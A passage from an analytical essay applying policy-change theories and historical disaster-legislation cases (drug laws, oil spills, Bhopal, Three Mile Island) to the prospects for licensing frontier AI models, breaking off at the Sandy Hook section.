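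A related objection applies to windows in general. If the only evidence that a window was open is that a law passed, the theory can't be proved wrong. Nicole Herweg, Reimut Zohlnhöfer and colleagues have since 2015 proposed hypotheses based on conditions that researchers can check in advance. For example, a worsening condition should be more likely to open a window if it threatens the re-election of the people in power, and a proposal that fails the specialists' criteria should be less likely to reach the agenda. They also separate the window in which an issue reaches the agenda from a later one in which legislators bargain over the text. An AI bill could reach the agenda in the first window and fail in the second.

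The theory's concepts are loose enough for researchers to use them in different ways. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory, but only 334 that qualified as applications of it. They accept the criticism that many applications lack rigour and define the central terms inconsistently. Their book offers reasonable guidance on doing better, but it is mostly a plan for future research. Anyone who claims that "the window is open" for AI regulation still needs to specify which officials are paying attention, which proposal is ready and who has a motive to pass it.

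Critics have also doubted that the streams are independent. Gary Mucciaroni argued in 1992 that problems, solutions and politics influence each other all the time. Cairney and Zahariadis write, for example, that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know a solution exists. Kingdon accepted that the streams sometimes connect before a window opens, and Zahariadis defends their independence as an assumption that keeps researchers from presuming that every solution is a response to a problem. Politicians may avoid discussing loss of control of AI systems because no solution looks feasible. If so, a credible way to test or verify models would help create demand for its own adoption.

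### Images, venues and sudden change

Kingdon's theory does less to explain why the wait for a window can be so long. Baumgartner and Jones addressed this in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They took the term "punctuated equilibrium" from the biologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had argued that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

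In their account, policy stays stable because a policy monopoly, a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups, controls the issue. The group depends on a policy image, a simple, widely shared and usually favourable way of understanding the issue. It also depends on a friendly venue, an institution that has authority over the issue and accepts the image. Limited attention protects this arrangement, because Congress as a whole can consider only a few issues at a time. It leaves the rest to committees and agencies, where the people with the most interest in a subject make small adjustments. A complaint leads to a small correction, which reduces the pressure for a larger one.

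Baumgartner and Jones's leading example was civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s officials presented it as cheap and modern. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Developers needed a licence for every reactor but seldom had serious trouble getting one.

In the 1960s critics began to describe nuclear power as a danger to health and the environment, and took their case to licensing hearings, courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Critical press coverage gave more politicians a reason to get involved, and their hearings produced more critical coverage. This positive feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely, explains how a modest shift in image or venue can lead to an abrupt change of policy. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee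 in 1977. After 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades.

The nuclear case also shows that a strict licensing law can be applied leniently. Developers needed a licence under both the old and new regimes, but officials who wanted the industry to grow ran the old one, while the industry's critics could intervene effectively in the new one. A law that required licences for frontier models and gave the job to an agency responsible for promoting AI could therefore restrict developers less than its text suggests.

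Images can shift more than once. Cairney and Zahariadis describe how people have seen tobacco as a popular product that brings in jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful product that adults may choose to use, and as part of a public health "epidemic". Each image makes a different set of policies seem normal.

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner put more weight on institutional friction, the effort needed to get any decision through a political system. Suppose the case for regulating AI grows by two points a year, and a legislature acts only when the law has fallen ten points behind. It does nothing for four years and makes a ten-point change in the fifth. A legislature that acts on a four-point gap would make a four-point change every two years. If AI policy works this way, American states should pass frequent and fairly mild laws, while Congress does very little for a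 long time and then possibly makes a large change. The example assumes that pressure accumulates. If the public forgets each incident before the next one, Congress may never reach its threshold.

The usual objection to punctuated-equilibrium theory is that it can't predict when a change will come or what it will contain. Baumgartner and Jones accept this, but claim to predict the overall pattern, in which very small and very large changes are both more common than steady adjustment would produce. Researchers can check that pattern against budgets and laws. The theory is therefore of little help in deciding whether to campaign for a particular bill this year. It is more useful as a warning that several quiet years are poor evidence that the next year will be quiet.

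### Why strict measures stall in ordinary years

Image and friction don't explain why strict measures in particular have so much trouble. One explanation is the economist Mancur Olson's argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group with a common interest will often fail to act on it, because each member gains from success whether or not they contribute. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake is much easier to organise.

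Suppose a licensing bill would cost each of five developers $1 billion and would be worth $40 to each of 250 million people. The total benefit would be $10 billion, twice the total cost. If a developer can lower the bill's chance of passing by two percentage points with $10 million of lobbying, it saves $20 million on average. A citizen who donates $20 to the campaign for the bill breaks even only if that donation raises the chance of passing by 50 points, so individual citizens have almost no financial reason to contribute.

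Yet legislatures do pass laws of this kind. James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. He called the combination of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits "entrepreneurial politics", because it takes someone like Ralph Nader, who campaigned for car safety in the 1960s, to mobilise a public that would otherwise stay passive. A scandal or crisis makes this easier. On Wilson's account, Olson's obstacle is serious but not permanent, and overcoming it depends on someone like Kingdon's policy entrepreneur. A wealthy donor who cares enough about the risk can also pay for a campaign without waiting for 250 million people to contribute.

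Licensing may also be less costly for some developers than the example assumes. A large developer can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue than a start-up can, and might welcome a licence that keeps competitors out. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason. Licensing would then set large developers against smaller ones, and could be easier to pass than Olson's argument implies. But the companies that supported it would also try to shape its conditions, which might make it less effective.

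A second obstacle is the number of people and bodies that can block a change. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, argue that formal and informal rules shape the politics in every part of Kingdon's theory. George Tsebelis analyzes such rules in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change, such as the House, the Senate or the president. A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. The range of proposals that can pass usually shrinks as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart.

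For example, on an invented scale of strictness, no rule is at 0, a transparency law is at 2 and licensing is at 7. Three veto players have ideal policies at 2, 4 and 6, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. If there is currently no rule, the most reluctant player accepts anything up to 4, the next anything up to 8, and the third anything on the scale. The transparency law therefore passes, but the most reluctant player blocks licensing. Persuading the other two to want stricter rules doesn't change this. If a crisis moves the most reluctant player's ideal from 2 to 4, anything up to 8 can pass, including licensing.

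In the model, passing the milder law first can also prevent licensing from passing later. Suppose the transparency law is already in force when the crisis moves the reluctant player to 4. That player is now only two points from the status quo and will accept nothing beyond 6, so licensing fails, although it would have passed if there had been no law at all. However, the model assumes that the transparency law doesn't change anyone's preferences. An advocate who defends the milder law as a step towards licensing needs to believe that it would win over reluctant players, and that this would outweigh the loss of urgency.

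Tsebelis's theory explains when policy change is possible but not when it happens. A crisis might make agreement among all the veto players possible, but the measure could still fail because no one had written it or because Congress was busy with something else.

### Licensing under the two theories

In an ordinary year, licensing of frontier models does poorly on most of Kingdon's criteria. It would be hard to carry out, because a regulator is difficult to staff and a computing threshold is difficult to keep up to date. Governments already require approval for drugs and aircraft, so the principle is familiar, but many AI specialists worry about slowing research or losing ground to China. RAND's experts also expected little from Congress. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that specialists will weaken licensing into registration, reporting, government testing without the power to refuse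 a release, or something similar.

A serious incident would help licensing only if people blamed the release of an unsafe model, and not just a criminal or a badly protected network. Someone would also need to have a finished bill, and congressional leaders and the president would need a reason to support it. In the invented example at the start, a crisis raised licensing's chance of adoption from 2% to 40%. On Kingdon's account, a figure like 40% makes sense only if the bill is ready. Otherwise, a crisis might leave the chance close to 2% and mainly help a reporting rule that already has a text and sponsors.

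In punctuated-equilibrium theory, AI policy depends mainly on how people see AI and who has authority over it. In Schiff's documents, the overwhelming majority of the events and indicators that officials cited concerned economic benefits and geopolitical competition, which give AI the kind of favourable image that protects an industry. But AI has never had a single friendly venue like the old joint committee on atomic energy. State legislatures and the EU also make rules for it, and critics who fail in one place can try another, so the industry's position may be less secure than that of nuclear power in the 1950s. Preemption would reduce the number of venues, which helps explain why it matters so much to both sides. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead shift authority by giving the main decision to the Department of Homeland Security, whose job is security rather than promoting commerce.

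| | Multiple-streams theory | Punctuated-equilibrium theory |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in an ordinary year | Specialists drop it or dilute it before a vote | It stalls while AI's image and venues remain favourable |
| Sign that a change is near | A finished bill with sponsors, waiting for an occasion | More critical coverage, and new committees or agencies claiming authority |
| After a serious incident | Licensing can pass if a bill is ready and leaders are receptive; otherwise a milder bill that is ready has the advantage | Little changes if the old image is intact; if it was already weakening, change can be large |
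| Route to licensing | Can follow a milder law that sets a precedent | More likely a jump than a steady tightening |
| After adoption | No clear prediction | The new rules tend to last, because a new image and new institutions protect them |
| Evidence against the theory | Strict laws that officials often write from scratch after an incident | A general pattern of steady movement from reporting to audits to licences |

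The theories differ less about incidents than this comparison might suggest. Kingdon thought that an event seldom holds attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds", which is close to saying that the image must have begun to change. The theories differ more on what an observer should watch. Under Kingdon's theory, an observer would follow draft bills and the people promoting them, and under Baumgartner and Jones's, press coverage and disputes over which committee or agency is in charge.

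Neither theory predicts that a crisis will favour safety. Opponents of regulation also have policy entrepreneurs and finished drafts, and they can use a policy window that opens for reasons other than safety. For example, if news of a Chinese breakthrough persuaded Congress that American developers were falling behind, it might see slow progress as the problem and a law preempting state safety rules as the solution.

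## Statistical and documentary tests of the two theories

Baumgartner and Jones's claim about the overall pattern of policy change is the easiest part of either theory to test, because governments keep long records of their budgets and laws. Kingdon's theory has no comparable statistic, so researchers have examined it by comparing disasters, reading official documents and writing several hundred case studies.

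### How researchers measure punctuation

A national government deals with thousands of mostly unrelated problems, and in any year some get worse while others improve. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) argue in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* that if governments responded in proportion to these problems, the yearly changes in what they do would roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Punctuated-equilibrium theory instead predicts a taller peak near zero, fewer moderate changes, and "fat tails", meaning that very large changes happen far more often than on a bell curve. To test this, researchers pool yearly percentage changes across many budget categories or topics of legislation and compare their distribution with a normal curve.

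The usual measure is kurtosis, which increases as the tails get fatter:

kurtosis = average of ((change − mean) ÷ standard deviation)⁴

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose one budget alternates between rising 7% and falling 7% each year, while another stays the same in 98 years out of 100, rises 50% in one year and falls 50% in one year. The annual changes in both budgets have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, but their kurtosis is 1 for the first budget and 50 for the second.

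Because of the fourth power, a single freak year can dominate the result. Many researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis. To calculate it, they consider every possible set of four changes, arranged in order of size, and every possible pair:

L-kurtosis = ¼ × average of ((largest − smallest) − 3 × (gap between the middle two)) ÷ (½ × average gap within a pair)

L-kurtosis is 0 for evenly spread changes, about 0.123 for a normal distribution, and just under 1 at most. The choice of measure can matter a lot. For bills introduced in the US Congress, Baumgartner and colleagues calculated a kurtosis of 66 in the Senate and 13 in the House, but the L-kurtosis values were almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.21.

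### Budgets jump more than laws do

Baumgartner and colleagues analysed 32 series of data from the United States, Denmark and Belgium and found none that was normal. These are some of the American results:

| US government activity | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 0.12 |
| Bills introduced in the House | 0.21 |
| Presidential election results, by county | 0.25 |
| Executive orders | 0.25 |
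| Laws passed | 0.25 |
| *New York Times* stories | 0.28 |
| House hearings | 0.33 |
| Budget authority in 62 spending categories | 0.48 |
| Total federal spending | 0.54 |

Budgets were also the most punctuated series in the other two countries, at 0.43 and 0.49 in Denmark and 0.64 in Belgium, though the Belgian data cover only ten yearly changes. Earlier studies found the same shape in the national budgets of seven countries. In France, where the records go back to 1820, the shape remained after researchers excluded periods of war and occupation, so outside shocks can't be the whole explanation.

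Baumgartner and colleagues also tested whether punctuation increases as decisions become harder to make. They expected the least in elections and news coverage, more in lawmaking and the most in budgets, and they conclude that the data strongly support this. The support is weaker for American lawmaking. The average L-kurtosis is 0.26 for elections and news, the same for bills, hearings, executive orders and laws, and 0.51 for budgets. Average ordinary kurtosis does increase from 12 to 29 at the lawmaking stage, but Baumgartner and colleagues consider it the less accurate measure. A law needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and usually the president, while an executive order needs one signature, yet the two have the same score.

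The idea that Congress will do little about AI for years and then make a large change therefore has less statistical support than the budget figures suggest. The figures for laws also measure Congress's attention to a topic rather than how strict its laws are. Baumgartner and colleagues sorted each year's laws into 19 topics and recorded how each topic's share changed, so ten reporting laws on technology would count as a bigger change than one law requiring a licence for every frontier model.

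### What the distributions can't show

These measurements don't make it easier to predict when the next jump will come, and a change of government doesn't seem to be a useful guide either. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study by John and Jennings of the Queen's speech, in which the British government set out its plans for the year. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in a new government's first year, which is about what chance would produce if governments last four or five years.

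The pattern also does not show whether a jump will make rules stricter or looser. But governments increase their attention to a topic more abruptly than they reduce it, and Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that agencies, budgets and habits keep a policy going after the original problem has eased. If Congress created an AI safety agency after an incident, the agency could outlast public interest in the incident.

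Fat tails can also appear without any punctuation. If yearly changes in 100 programmes all follow normal distributions, with a standard deviation of one point for 95 programmes and ten points for the other five, each programme has a kurtosis of 3, but the pooled data have a kurtosis of about 42. Mixing stable and volatile programmes could therefore produce some of the punctuation in the published figures. Institutional friction is also not the only possible cause, because the news that reaches governments is punctuated too, as the score for *New York Times* stories shows. Baumgartner and colleagues accept this last point and suggest that fads and imitation may contribute.

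Researchers also dispute how the largest changes are distributed. Baumgartner and colleagues found that budget changes fit a power law, in which the chance of a change larger than x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. If the exponent were −2, for example, changes of more than 40% would be a quarter as common as changes of more than 20%. Changes in laws fit a power law only in the middle of the range. The evidence was a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn that such graphs can mislead. Breunig and Jones had co-written the earlier study. The fat tails don't depend on the power law, but any estimate of the odds of an extreme change that relied on it would be poorly supported.

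### When disasters attract attention

The political scientist Thomas Birkland did the best-known research on what sets off a change. He defines a focusing event as sudden, rare and harmful to one place or community, and he includes events that only reveal the possibility of greater harm in the future. A warning shot from an AI system could therefore qualify even if it hurt few people, but a gradual rise in AI-assisted fraud would not. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because an event can meet every condition and still change nothing.

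Birkland explains in *After Disaster* (1997) that the effect varies with the type of disaster. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings to measure attention. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, his model related the growth in attention to media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many groups mobilised to discuss it, and the tone of what people said about existing policy. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, because earthquakes had "more politics".

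At hearings about a particular earthquake or hurricane, witnesses mostly discussed relief for the victims. At hearings not about a specific event, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, the federal effort to limit damage in advance. Seismologists and engineers had formed an organised community that kept asking for prevention between disasters. No comparable group existed for hurricanes at the time, even though they regularly caused great damage.

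An organised community doesn't guarantee a result, because its opponents may be organised too. The Exxon Valdez oil spill caused highly visible damage and ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to the already fierce conflict over nuclear power. AI safety is closer to nuclear power than to oil spills, because it has had organised advocates and opponents for several years and the harm from a model that evaded its developer's control might be hard to see.

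Birkland mainly measured attention, which doesn't necessarily lead to policy change. The largest test of whether disasters change policy is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), which followed 85 countries over eight years using a dataset of 10,976 events. It compared improvements in countries' disaster policies with the number of natural disasters they had suffered and with the deaths, economic losses and people affected. After adjusting for national income, type of hazard and the initial quality of each country's policies, it found that neither more disasters nor worse ones were generally associated with better policy.

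This is strong evidence that governments don't learn automatically from harm, but it doesn't show that disasters never matter. An average over 85 countries could hide a few cases in which a prepared group used a disaster to change policy. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt stresses the political aftermath of each event. Also, a company could usually be blamed for an AI incident, but seldom for a flood or storm.

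Research on American gun laws has found that an event can increase legislative activity without producing stricter rules. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that a mass shooting led to a 15% rise in the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the following year. The number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions rose sharply when Republicans controlled the legislature, while there was no significant effect on the laws passed when Democrats did. If AI incidents worked the same way, the number of bills introduced afterwards would be a poor predictor of how much stricter the law would become.

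Attention also depends on what else is in the news. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They estimated that a disaster during the Olympic Games needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving American relief. Since the date of a disaster does not depend on the Olympics, this is fairly good evidence that news coverage itself affects what officials do. However, passing a law requires attention to last for months, while a relief payment takes a single decision by an agency. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public alarm fades once people realise what a solution would cost, but he did not say how quickly this happens.

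### Several hundred applications of Kingdon's theory

*A River Runs Through It* (Michael Jones, Holly Peterson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 311 articles that applied multiple-streams theory between 2000 and 2013. The articles covered 65 countries and 22 policy areas, so researchers had clearly found the theory useful far beyond Washington, but they applied it inconsistently. Most articles used its main terms, such as streams and windows, but many left out the more specific concepts that make those terms testable, such as the criteria specialists use to judge a proposal.

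Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, attribute this to the theory's intuitive appeal and low "barrier to entry". A researcher can describe almost any new law as the result of a problem, a solution and favourable politics coming together, without learning much about other theories of policy. Cairney and Jones found that most applications engaged only superficially with that wider literature. DeLeo and colleagues add that the research is scattered across journals and edited books, and attribute some of the inconsistency to Kingdon's many metaphors.

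Publication continued after the criticism, apparently at a faster rate. The 2016 review covered 311 articles, about 22 a year, and DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 for 2014 to 2022, about 37 a year, although the two reviews may have used different inclusion rules. If each study uses its own definition of an open window, several hundred of them don't add up to a test of whether windows matter. They are better evidence that the theory helps people describe policy changes after the fact.

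### What official AI documents cite

Schiff's study of federal AI strategy is more systematic than most of these applications. He took 66 documents the White House had collected on its AI website, removed a duplicate and two that hardly discussed AI, and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and indicators they mentioned. He calculated each label's share within each document so that a few very long reports could not dominate the totals.

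Nearly 96% of the focusing events in the documents were what Schiff calls traditional, such as technical advances, military developments and industry's adoption of AI. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. By 2020 the press had reported wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned publicly about AI, but the documents mentioned almost none of this. Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the main theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. For instance, officials often valued public trust in AI because it would encourage people to use the technology.

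The proposed solutions followed the same priorities, with 53% covering cooperation between government and industry, research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training. The documents frequently called for public participation, but only 13 mentioned public opinion as a factor, and the concrete plans relied on experts from government and industry. This fits Kingdon's account of specialists working on proposals away from public view.

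The 96% figure depends on a broad definition. Schiff counted technical milestones and victories in games as focusing events, which Birkland's definition would exclude because they harmed nobody, and he acknowledges the difference. He also labelled all the paragraphs himself, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed. The incidents may have influenced legislators or the public without appearing in the documents, which came mostly from executive agencies. But if early AI incidents had opened a window within those agencies, their strategy papers would probably have mentioned them more often.

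Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?*, apply Kingdon's theory to generative AI and treat the launch of ChatGPT as the focusing event, a similarly broad use of the term. They add a technology stream to the original three and argue that the largest technology companies influence all four, from how officials define the problem to which solutions are available. If they are right, the companies that a strict measure would restrict also help decide which proposals are ready when a window opens. The article uses the theory to interpret events but doesn't test it against another explanation.

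## Disasters and national safety laws, 1937 to 2022

Averages over thousands of disasters do not explain why a few led to major laws. The United States has several famous examples, and *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* describes a "pattern of environmental crisis and legislative response" among them. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) discusses the general form of this idea, the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event alarms the public and politicians respond with new rules.

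A fair comparison must also include disasters that no law followed. Of seven well-known disasters between 1937 and 2022, three led Congress to pass strict laws, one led to a disclosure law, and one led to tighter regulation without a major new statute. The other two were school shootings. Congress passed no law after one and a narrow law after the other. Outside AI, the equivalent of a strict AI measure is a binding rule that keeps a product or activity off the market until it meets a standard.

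### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug act

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. That September the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections that patients had taken safely as tablets. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and its laboratory checked only the flavour, appearance and smell. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), more than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered most of the 240 gallons, but they could legally seize the product only because the name "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

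A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill, describes a long campaign of attrition. The bill's opponents included makers of patent medicines, apple growers who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, and publishers who feared losing advertising. Nearly every member of the House had an affected business in their district. The FDA and a group of national women's organisations supported the bill, but most of the public had never heard of it. The *New York Times* seems to have mentioned it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers nevertheless thought that some law was always likely to pass, and that the real fight was over how much of the bill would survive.

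None of the drafts required a company to get approval before selling a new drug. The drafters' task was to revise the law within the existing system, in which officials acted after a violation. Cavers wrote that licensing would have protected consumers much better but was not politically practicable, and that the scientific problems might not yet be solvable. This is an example of the filter Kingdon described.

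The deaths reversed that judgement within weeks. Senator Royal Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced bills to keep new drugs off the market until the government had considered evidence of their safety. The Senate passed Copeland's version without debate, Chapman's went into the larger bill, and President Roosevelt signed the result on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*, the act began to turn the FDA from a policing agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated drugs before they were sold.

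The Elixir disaster helped the rest of the bill much less, because it had discredited only the sale of untested medicines and opponents of the other parts remained about as strong as before. In March 1938 Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which in most cases could only order an advertiser to stop. In June the apple growers won an extra way to challenge regulations in court, although House and Senate negotiators softened it.

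### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

A weakness in the 1938 act favoured manufacturers. If the FDA did not act on an application within 60 days, the drug could go on sale automatically. Congress removed this default in 1962 through a bill that had begun as an effort to lower prices.

Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) reports that Kefauver's subcommittee collected more than 10,000 pages of testimony in 17 months, including evidence that Upjohn charged 14 cents for a diabetes tablet that cost one cent to make. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years for a fixed 8% fee.

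The manufacturers presented the bill as a communist attack on free enterprise and bought advertisements in popular magazines that compared American drug research with the Soviet Union's. The American Medical Association, which relied heavily on drug advertising in its journal, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug was effective. Kefauver refused to drop any provision, and the Kennedy administration stopped supporting the bill.

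Meanwhile, companies were selling thalidomide, a sedative that some women took for morning sickness, in more than 40 countries. In an interview for the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the FDA historian John Swann says the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, found the evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical research and sent the application back. After a British journal reported nerve damage in patients, she also asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked it to severe limb defects. Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, plus an unknown number of stillbirths. There were about 17 cases in the United States, roughly ten from samples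 that Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors as part of a supposed clinical trial.

Thalidomide became a focusing event in the United States mostly because Kefauver, acting as a policy entrepreneur, used it to revive his drug bill. A heart specialist, Helen Taussig, told Congress about the birth defects in the spring of 1962, and the *New York Times* and the Associated Press carried short reports, but little followed. In July, Kefauver's staff gave the *Washington Post* the story of Kelsey's resistance, and the paper put it on the front page. Both chambers then passed a drug law unanimously, and Kennedy signed it in October, less than three months after the article appeared.

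The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve it explicitly. The agency also gained control of prescription drug advertising. The law left out Kefauver's proposed changes to patents and prices. What had gone wrong did not closely determine which provisions survived. As *New Rules for New Drugs* points out, nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked, so the requirement to prove effectiveness did not address the disaster. But unlike a patent rule, it fit the public demand for protection from dangerous medicines. Dropping the patent rule also removed one of the industry's main objections. Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) reported that the law would make little difference to the leading companies because their standards were already high.

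The Cato Institute (2024), which favours lighter regulation, disputes the usual story of a greedy company and a far-sighted agency. It argues that nobody, including Merrell, knew of the link to birth defects when the company applied, and that the FDA learned of it when the public did. This is compatible with Swann's account, since Kelsey had asked for evidence about pregnancy without knowing what it would show. But it means that the old law had worked, and that Congress strengthened a licensing system that had already largely prevented a disaster.

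### Exxon Valdez after fourteen years of failed bills

The history of oil-spill law is especially useful for judging how much a disaster helps a bill, because several large disasters failed to advance one that was already written. Congressman Walter Jones, who chaired the responsible House committee, traced the effort to pass it back to 1975 in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989). The bill would have made spillers strictly liable for damage up to a limit and created a fund, paid for by a fee on oil, to compensate victims beyond that limit.

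The tanker *Argo Merchant* spilled about 8.5 million gallons of oil off Nantucket in December 1976, and the House passed the bill by 322 votes to 59 in September 1977. The *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978. The Ixtoc I well released at least 125 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico from June 1979, and the House passed the bill again in 1980, by 288 to 11. The House passed it in five Congresses altogether, and the Senate twice passed its own version, but the two chambers never agreed on a text.

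The main obstacle was disagreement over whether the federal law should preempt the states' own funds and liability rules. The House wanted a single national system, and states with stricter rules did not want to lose them. *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez* calls the issue an "insurmountable obstacle" before 1989. Competing crises also hurt the bill. In 1980 its sponsors attached it to the bill that became Superfund, a programme to clean up toxic waste sites, because the buried waste at Love Canal in New York had made such cleanup urgent. Negotiators then dropped the oil provisions. In 1986 Congress approved a tax for an oil-spill fund but did not pass the law needed to put it into operation.

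On 24 March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil, far less than Ixtoc I had. That June, the federal cleanup fund held $7.3 million, and Exxon had already spent over $200 million on the spill. Seventeen months after the accident, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. According to *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* (Price, 1991), the act raised shipowners' liability and phased in double hulls on most tankers in American waters. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* cites a Coast Guard estimate that a double hull would have cut the *Exxon Valdez* spill by up to 60%, though the oil industry had long argued that double hulls did not prevent spills.

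Congress sided with the states on preemption and left their liability laws in force. The spill was probably not the only reason. George Mitchell of Maine, a leading opponent of preemption, had become Senate majority leader in January 1989, two months before the accident. Other tankers then ran aground or leaked off several American coasts, which kept spills in the news while the committees worked.

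In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well released at least ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez* had. The House narrowly passed a bill to tighten offshore drilling rules, but the Senate never voted on it. The Interior Department instead reorganised its drilling regulator and issued new safety rules under its existing powers.

### Disclosure after Bhopal, self-policing after Three Mile Island

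In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people within days. It was by far the deadliest of the seven disasters. In August 1985, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital, so Americans could no longer see the danger as foreign.

Labour unions and environmental groups had already won laws in many states giving workers or neighbours a right to know about hazardous chemicals. The Superfund programme needed renewal, so supporters of a national right-to-know law had a bill to attach it to. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act as part of the renewal in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal. The Reagan administration and much of the chemical industry had resisted a public inventory of emissions but accepted emergency planning more readily.

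The act requires plants to tell local authorities which dangerous chemicals they store and to report their releases each year for a public database. It does not allow anyone to close a plant because its releases are high. Even so, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by roughly 45% in the decade after 1988. Some of that drop came from other regulations and from changes in how companies estimated releases, so the effect of disclosure alone is uncertain. Stricter rules followed in 1990, when the Clean Air Act amendments required plants to have plans for preventing accidents and created an independent board to investigate them.

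The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, melted about half of a reactor's core but caused no immediate deaths. Responsibility was hard to assign because a valve had stuck open, operators had misread what was happening, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had failed to spread the lessons of a similar incident at another plant. President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, recommended that a single administrator replace the five NRC commissioners, but Congress kept the commissioners. The House also rejected a proposed six-month moratorium on construction permits.

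The NRC already had strict powers, so it could act without a new statute. It issued no new full-power operating licences for more than a year and ordered changes to control rooms and operator training. It also required emergency plans for the area around each plant. Suffolk County in New York refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham reactor, and the finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, never went into commercial operation.

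Within nine months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up their own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspected every plant and shared its confidential ratings with the heads of the other companies, who knew that another serious accident anywhere would threaten them all. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the sociologist Joseph Rees considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but it depended on the government. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little improvement. That changed after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

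### Sandy Hook and Uvalde

On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Obama asked Congress to ban many semi-automatic rifles and extend background checks to more gun sales. Legislators could draw on the text of an earlier federal ban on such rifles, in force from 1994 to 2004, and on proposals more than a decade old to cover private sales at gun shows.

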